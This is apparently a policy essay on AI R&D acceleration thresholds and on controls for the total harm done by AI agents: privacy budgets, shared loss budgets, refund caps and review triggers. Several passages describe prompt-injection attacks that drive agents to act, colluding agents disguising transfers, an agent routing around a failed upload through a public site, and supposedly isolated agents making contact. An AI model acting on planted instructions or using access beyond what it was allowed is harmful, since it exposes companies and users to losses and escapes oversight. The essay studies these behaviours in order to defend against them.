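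Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee their actions, and how companies divide their computing power. These figures could change before a new model's scores do, although they measure the inputs to research more than the resulting progress.

The table also shows that the pace of work can more than double by the fifth generation even though no model speeds it up by more than a quarter compared with its predecessor. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic described the model's effect on the pace of internal research as "in line with current trends". That would be reassuring if the trend were steady, but the threshold is supposed to detect the trend itself.

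The fixed threshold also treats nearly identical rates of progress differently. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 corresponds to a 76-fold effective scale-up in a year, compared with 81-fold at exactly two. That difference is too small for any safeguard to be essential at 81-fold but unnecessary at 76-fold. The measurements are also much too rough to distinguish 1.97 from two. If the error around 1.97 followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be about a 46% chance that the true factor was above two. METR suggested that describing the August figure as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

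Any threshold will have cases just below it, but less should depend on which side they fall. The policy suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible. For example, a factor of 1.5 could trigger an external review, and a factor of 2 could trigger the remaining measures. The difference between 1.97 and 2.0 would then matter much less, because the review would already have started.

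### The case for counting expected progress

The best defence of the policy is that it does not require Anthropic to wait for a doubling to appear in the data. If researchers in the invented example noticed the pattern by the end of generation four, they could predict that the next generation would pass two and declare the threshold met almost nine months before the three-generation average passed two. Anthropic used this part of the policy in its November determination. Under a rule that covered only current models, the finding on Mythos 5.2 would have ended the assessment.

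The policy also lets Anthropic consider unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by one sudden jump with the Mythos models and otherwise steady progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule out this explanation because they continue the faster trend.

Forecasters can still mistake a temporary gain for a lasting one. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well. This would mean that progress has sped up, but that the lasting change is less than a doubling. If Anthropic acts on a forecast that proves too high, it will have strengthened its safeguards earlier than necessary. That mistake is usually easier to correct than waiting for proof when the faster trend is real,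 which would delay the safeguards until after several more generations of models.

Outsiders still need a way to check whether the forecasts are accurate. METR has seen forecasts for a future model, so once that model exists, METR could compare them with the results and publish how far off they were. Anthropic could allow this without revealing the confidential figures.

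## Controls on total harm: budgets, caps and review

Most organisations that deploy agents mainly need to limit things they can already count, such as dollars, messages and records. They can keep their tiers and add a control on the total, such as a budget that every action draws on, a cap, a rule for rating things together when they combine, or a trigger that prompts a review of a tier when circumstances change. All of these were in use before AI agents, and in 2026 several groups of researchers proposed versions of budgets and caps for agents.

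### Privacy budgets

Differential privacy has the budget with the firmest mathematical basis. It is a method of publishing statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about any one member. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used it successfully.

Software adds random noise to each answer, and a number called ε (epsilon) sets how much the answer may reveal. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>. Under the basic composition rule, the costs of separate queries on the same data add up:

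$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_k$$

Suppose a hospital sets a total privacy budget of 1, and each query uses 0.1. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour is in the data could become at most 52.5% confident after one answer. After ten answers the limit is 73%, and the hospital stops answering. If it had no budget and answered fifty queries, the limit would be 99.3%. A scheme that rated each query separately would have approved all fifty, because each reveals almost nothing.

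The sum is an upper limit even if the queries overlap, or if the person asking chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers. But somebody still has to choose the total, and refilling the budget can undermine it. If the hospital renewed its budget of 1 every month for the same records, the total after a year would be 12. The factor e<sup>12</sup> is about 163,000, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. A software vendor may still advertise that re-identifying anyone is impossible. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is intended to help organisations judge such claims.

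### Budgets for groups of agents

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a single budget shared by all of a company's agents. Before an agent acts, software that the agent cannot alter estimates how much the company would still lose after any refund or recovery, and charges that amount to the budget. If the charge would exceed what is left, the software refuses the action or refers it to a person.

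Mohammadi tested this in a simulation of fifty purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company would accept at most $250,000 of possible losses a day. News of a price rise then gave every agent a good reason to buy at once. With only individual limits, the agents exceeded the company's daily limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times that limit on average. A thousand agents reached 48 times the daily limit. Ten agents stayed within it, so a company that tested a small group before expanding would have missed the problem. With the shared budget, losses stayed at about half the daily limit regardless of the number of agents.

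The shared budget also reduced losses when attackers split a large transfer into small orders. When they split $1.5 million this way, the individual limits let all of it through, while the shared budget let through $459,000, however finely they divided it.

These results depend on correct loss estimates, which the simulation supplied. When Mohammadi simulated a shared event that cut the average recovery from 75% of an order's value to 25%, actual losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the account still showed room. The same happened in 77% of runs when colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable. Adding estimated losses is unsafe because one event can make many of the estimates wrong together, whereas privacy losses can be added safely because the mathematics covers the worst case. Such events are probably common. In public test records that Mohammadi examined, a single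 planted instruction led an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same kind of outside action.

The charge for each action can also miss rare losses, because Mohammadi sets it at the action's 95th percentile loss, a measure called value at risk. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $50,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95th percentile loss is zero, so fifty such actions would use none of the budget, although they would lose $100,000 on average. Charging the expected shortfall, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, would put $40,000 on each action. Fifty actions would then use $2 million of the budget, which is far too cautious but safer than charging nothing. Mohammadi acknowledges this defect in value at risk and says the budget could use another measure.

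Other proposals have the same difficulty with prices. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) deducts an amount for each action from a reserve, as an insurer might. *CENTRY* (2026) divides the allowable risk of one AI system among its data, hardware and models, much as British regulators divided Concorde's among possible failures.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) limits how much an agent does by counting its activity rather than putting a value on harm. In its example, a planted instruction makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. RATION records how many tool calls similar tasks normally need, how many of those calls change something, and how much text the model processes. It sets each limit at the 95th percentile of past normal runs.

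On the hardest of four tests, RATION reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5% without making the agent less useful. The cumulative limits account for only part of this reduction, because RATION also restricts which tools an agent may use. When an agent reaches a cumulative limit, the software prompts it to reconsider and then raises the limit by half, so after ten such prompts the limit would be about 58 times the original. Limits that the user states, such as a maximum of three emails, do block the agent. But every count resets with each new task, so an attacker who caused one restart per task would never come near a limit.

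### A daily limit on refunds

A cap is simpler than a budget of estimated losses because it limits a quantity that can be measured directly. Credit card limits, cloud computing quotas and checks on trades all work this way.

The retailer can set a much tighter cap on refunds that its own records do not support, for example because no courier has scanned a returned parcel, than on refunds as a whole. If its refunds average $20, its agent pays out $4 million on an ordinary day. A daily cap on all refunds would have to be higher than that, and would allow a loss of more than $20 million over five days. Suppose unsupported refunds normally come to $120,000 a day, and the retailer caps them at $250,000 a day. A flaw that made the agent accept any photograph as proof of damage could then cost at most $1.25 million in five days, instead of up to $50 million.

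The cap would also reveal the flaw. At the full rate of $10 million a day, the agent would reach it in 36 minutes. If somebody investigated at once and found the flaw, the loss would be $250,000.

The cap works only if it can stop payments. Knight Capital had a $2 million account limit, but the limit could not stop its orders. If it could have, trading would have ended within about three seconds, assuming the positions grew at an even pace.

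The software must also check the total before each payment. Mohammadi simulated an alternative that shut down all the agents once recorded losses reached the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when they were recorded instantly, but at 2.2 times the limit when recording was delayed. Even if the software checks first, two copies of the refund agent could each see $50 remaining and both spend it, so the software has to reserve the money before the agent acts, then confirm the payment or release the reservation.

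A cap takes effect whether claims rise because of a flaw or because the week is busy. If unsupported claims tripled to $360,000 a day after a holiday, $110,000 of them would exceed the cap. At $20 each, that is 5,500 refunds, which staff could review in about 46 hours at thirty seconds each. The retailer should therefore pass the excess claims to staff instead of refusing them. In Mohammadi's simulation, the budget allowed all the ordinary orders before the price rise but only 14% of the orders prompted by the rise, and later orders had to wait until the budget renewed. Some of the blocked orders would have benefited the company. Doubling the budget let more orders through, but losses then exceeded the company's limit in up to a third of runs.

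Attackers can exploit the same weakness by using up the cap with false claims, so that genuine customers have to wait. In the simulation, separate allowances for different groups of agents raised the work that an uninvolved group could complete during an attack from 48% of normal to 89%.

Activity also moves to whatever is uncapped. Fraudsters who cannot get refunds may ask for store credit, gift cards or replacement goods. An agent may look for another route without any bad intent, as Claude did when it tried a public code-sharing site after an internal upload failed. Separate caps can also add up to a loose overall limit. If the retailer capped each of its twelve national copies at $250,000 a day, together they could pay out $3 million a day. Mohammadi's software avoids this by checking every charge against the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the whole company.

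Finally, a patient attacker can stay below the cap. A fraud ring that took the unused $130,000 every day would collect about $47 million a year, nearly as much as the five-day flaw could cost without a cap. A second cap of $4.5 million a month would reduce that to about $11 million a year. In a simulated campaign spread over three periods, budgets that renewed each period let through 72% of what the attackers attempted.

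### Combined data and security categories

Data risks seldom share a common unit like dollars, so US federal agencies combine them by judgment. Under the FIPS 199 standard, agencies rate each type of information low, moderate or high according to the harm if someone reads it without permission, alters it or makes it unavailable. A system normally takes the highest rating of any information it holds. This is close to a pure worst-outcome rule, so a system holding a thousand low-rated datasets is still rated low.

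The companion guide, SP 800-60, allows for exceptions. A working draft of its next edition, NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), lists aggregation among the factors to consider when assigning a system's category. It notes that some information creates no privacy risk until someone combines it with other information. The risk also depends on context, and in one of the draft's examples, three lists contain the same names, addresses and phone numbers, but one is of newsletter subscribers, one of people claiming retirement benefits, and one of undercover police officers. The US Department of the Army's *Data Aggregation Framework* (2025) also gives guidance on assessing the risks of combined data.

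An AI agent makes it quick and easy to combine data. For example, an assessor might rate an office calendar, travel bookings and door-entry logs as low risk individually, but an agent with access to all three could work out when an executive will be alone. A rule on aggregation would require the assessor to rate the agent by what it can learn from everything it can read.

No numerical threshold determines when a combination of data sources belongs in a higher category, and a manager who would have to pay for stricter controls has a reason to decide that it doesn't. There are also too many combinations to check. An agent with twenty data sources has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. It would be easier to list the facts that would be dangerous to reveal and test whether the agent can find them.

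### Cumulative effects in environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. For decades, its rules were stricter about cumulative effects than almost any AI tier scheme. The 1978 wording, reproduced in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Terminology and Index* (2010), required agencies to consider an action's effect when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever took them. The rules stated that "individually minor but collectively significant actions" could do harm over time, and officials could not make an effect insignificant by dividing a project into small parts.

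The lowest tier in the same rules, the "categorical exclusion", exempted a type of action from individual study only if it had no significant effect "individually or cumulatively". The retailer's tiering of its refund agent would fail an equivalent test.

Agencies found the duty hard to carry out. The Clinton White House's *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis*, a chapter of the council's handbook, acknowledged that scientists and managers had no agreed method and that agencies kept facing costly lawsuits over how much to include. Decisions by more than 400 agencies might affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. Of 89 shorter assessments from the first half of 1992, only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. The gap was serious because agencies prepared about 45,000 shorter assessments a year and only 450 full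 ones.

The council's rule is no longer in force. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) shows that a 2020 revision repealed the definition of cumulative impact. According to Harvard Law School's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, the council restored it in 2022, then issued an interim rule revoking all its NEPA regulations in February 2025. That May, the Supreme Court ruled that NEPA does not require an agency to analyse the effects of separate projects. In *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, the council's chairman, Scarlett (2025), tells agencies they may still analyse those effects if it would help them decide, provided they explain where they set the limits of that analysis.

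The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the revocation final in January. Agencies must still follow the Act itself, which requires them to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of their own actions. Columbia Law School's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports that the Department of the Interior dropped its own requirement for cumulative analysis in February. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission followed in June. Its chair said the commission would no longer waste staff and applicants' time and money on analysis the law does not require, according to Anchondo and Farah's *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews* (2026). In *What's Left of NEPA?* (2026), Farber considers the Act dramatically weakened.

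The council revoked the rules because it concluded that it had no authority to keep them after President Trump withdrew the order behind them, so the repeal is not evidence against the idea that small environmental harms add up. But the complaint about cost is a fair warning for anyone drafting a similar rule for AI, because a duty to consider everyone's past, present and future actions has no obvious stopping point. It would be much easier to require each company to add up the harm from its own agents over a stated period, in units it already records.

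### When to reopen a tier

A correctly assigned tier can be wrong a year later. Zeltser's table includes expiry dates and reopening events to deal with this. Similarly, NEPA lets agencies rely on a broad study that covers many projects for five years, after which they must check that its assumptions still hold.

Five years is too long for most agents. If the refund agent's volume doubled every six months, after five years it would issue about 1,000 times as many refunds as when the retailer assessed it. A trigger based on the change itself would bring the review forward. The retailer might use these:

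| What changes | When to review the tier | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Refunds rise 50% above the level at the last full review | Rare failures become frequent |
| Connections | The agent gets a new tool, or another system starts using its records | An error can spread further |
| Near misses | Staff catch five serious errors in a month, or the agent reaches its daily cap | The error rate may have risen |
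| Model | The developer replaces or updates it | The old error rate may no longer apply |

The retailer should compare current volume with volume at the last full review, not with the previous month's. Growth of 10% a month would never set off a 50% trigger measured month by month, although volume would more than triple in a year. The retailer should also give connections more weight than a simple count would, because going from five connected systems to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45.

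The near-miss trigger has to allow for chance. If staff normally catch two serious errors a month, independently of one another, they will catch five or more in about one month in twenty. If the true rate triples to six, they will catch five or more in about 71% of months. A trigger lower than five would detect the change sooner but cause more unnecessary reviews. The trigger also relies on people reporting what they catch. If a manager treats every report as a failure, people will soon report less, and the drop will look like an improvement.

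Triggers could have helped before the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to reopen the assessment after any contact between supposedly isolated agents, it would have had to review its tests in May. The reviewers might still have reached the wrong conclusion, as staff did when they looked into the June alert.

### What the additions cost

In Mohammadi's test, reserving and confirming a charge took only 2.6 millionths of a second on one machine. A real system would be slower because it would have to save every charge and keep several machines in sync.

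Staff time and delays matter more. Suppose the retailer's staff must review 5,500 refunds a day on twenty busy days a year. At $30 an hour, that costs about $27,500 a year. If the cap would save $48.75 million in a five-day failure, it covers that cost if such failures happen more than once in about 1,800 years. Even if it saved only a tenth as much, one failure in about 180 years would be enough. This estimate leaves out the cost of building the cap and of annoying customers who have to wait, but those costs would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

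Reviewing every agent is harder to justify. A company with 500 agents would need about nine full-time staff to review each one twice a year, at 16 hours per review. Reviewing agents that only sort documents would waste the attention that tiers are supposed to save. The company could reserve full reviews for agents whose total harm could become serious, and use caps to keep others out of that group. For instance, growth in an agent's volume matters much less once a cap limits what it can pay out.

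### Harms that these controls do not reach

Mohammadi suggests keeping separate budgets for losses that do not convert into money, such as leaked data and service failures. That works when each loss has its own measure, such as records exposed or hours offline. But nobody has such a measure for how much a chatbot has distorted a person's beliefs, or how much skill a company loses when an agent takes over its complaint handling.

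A company could limit something related to harm instead, but that may restrict the wrong users. A daily cap on messages, for example, would probably restrict programmers but barely affect someone who asks for marriage advice every evening, even though Anthropic's data on Claude suggest that the person seeking advice is at much greater risk of disempowerment. Triggers are more useful here because a rise in complaints or flagged conversations can prompt a closer look without anyone having to say how much harm is acceptable.

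Limits on total harm also help little when one action can cause a catastrophe. For example, a company cannot rely on a yearly limit on disclosures of the key information for a biological weapon, because a single disclosure may be enough.

Harm spread over many companies is also hard to control, because each company limits only its own share. If 1,000 companies each limit their agents to two false police tips a day, the police can still receive 2,000 a day. Privacy budgets add up in the same way. If two companies hold records on the same person and each uses a budget of 1, the combined limit on that person's privacy loss is 2, although neither company's accounts show it. A shared ledger would solve this in principle, but competitors would have to report to it, and somebody would need the authority to set the total limit.

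The council's handbook suggests starting with whatever the harm affects, such as a fishery, and asking how much harm it can bear from all sources. For police tips, that would mean setting the limit at the tip line, where the police can count and filter submissions regardless of who sent them. Banks can do something similar for payments. This approach works when the harm has to pass through a place that somebody controls. There is no such place when thousands of separate assistants are making the public slightly worse informed.
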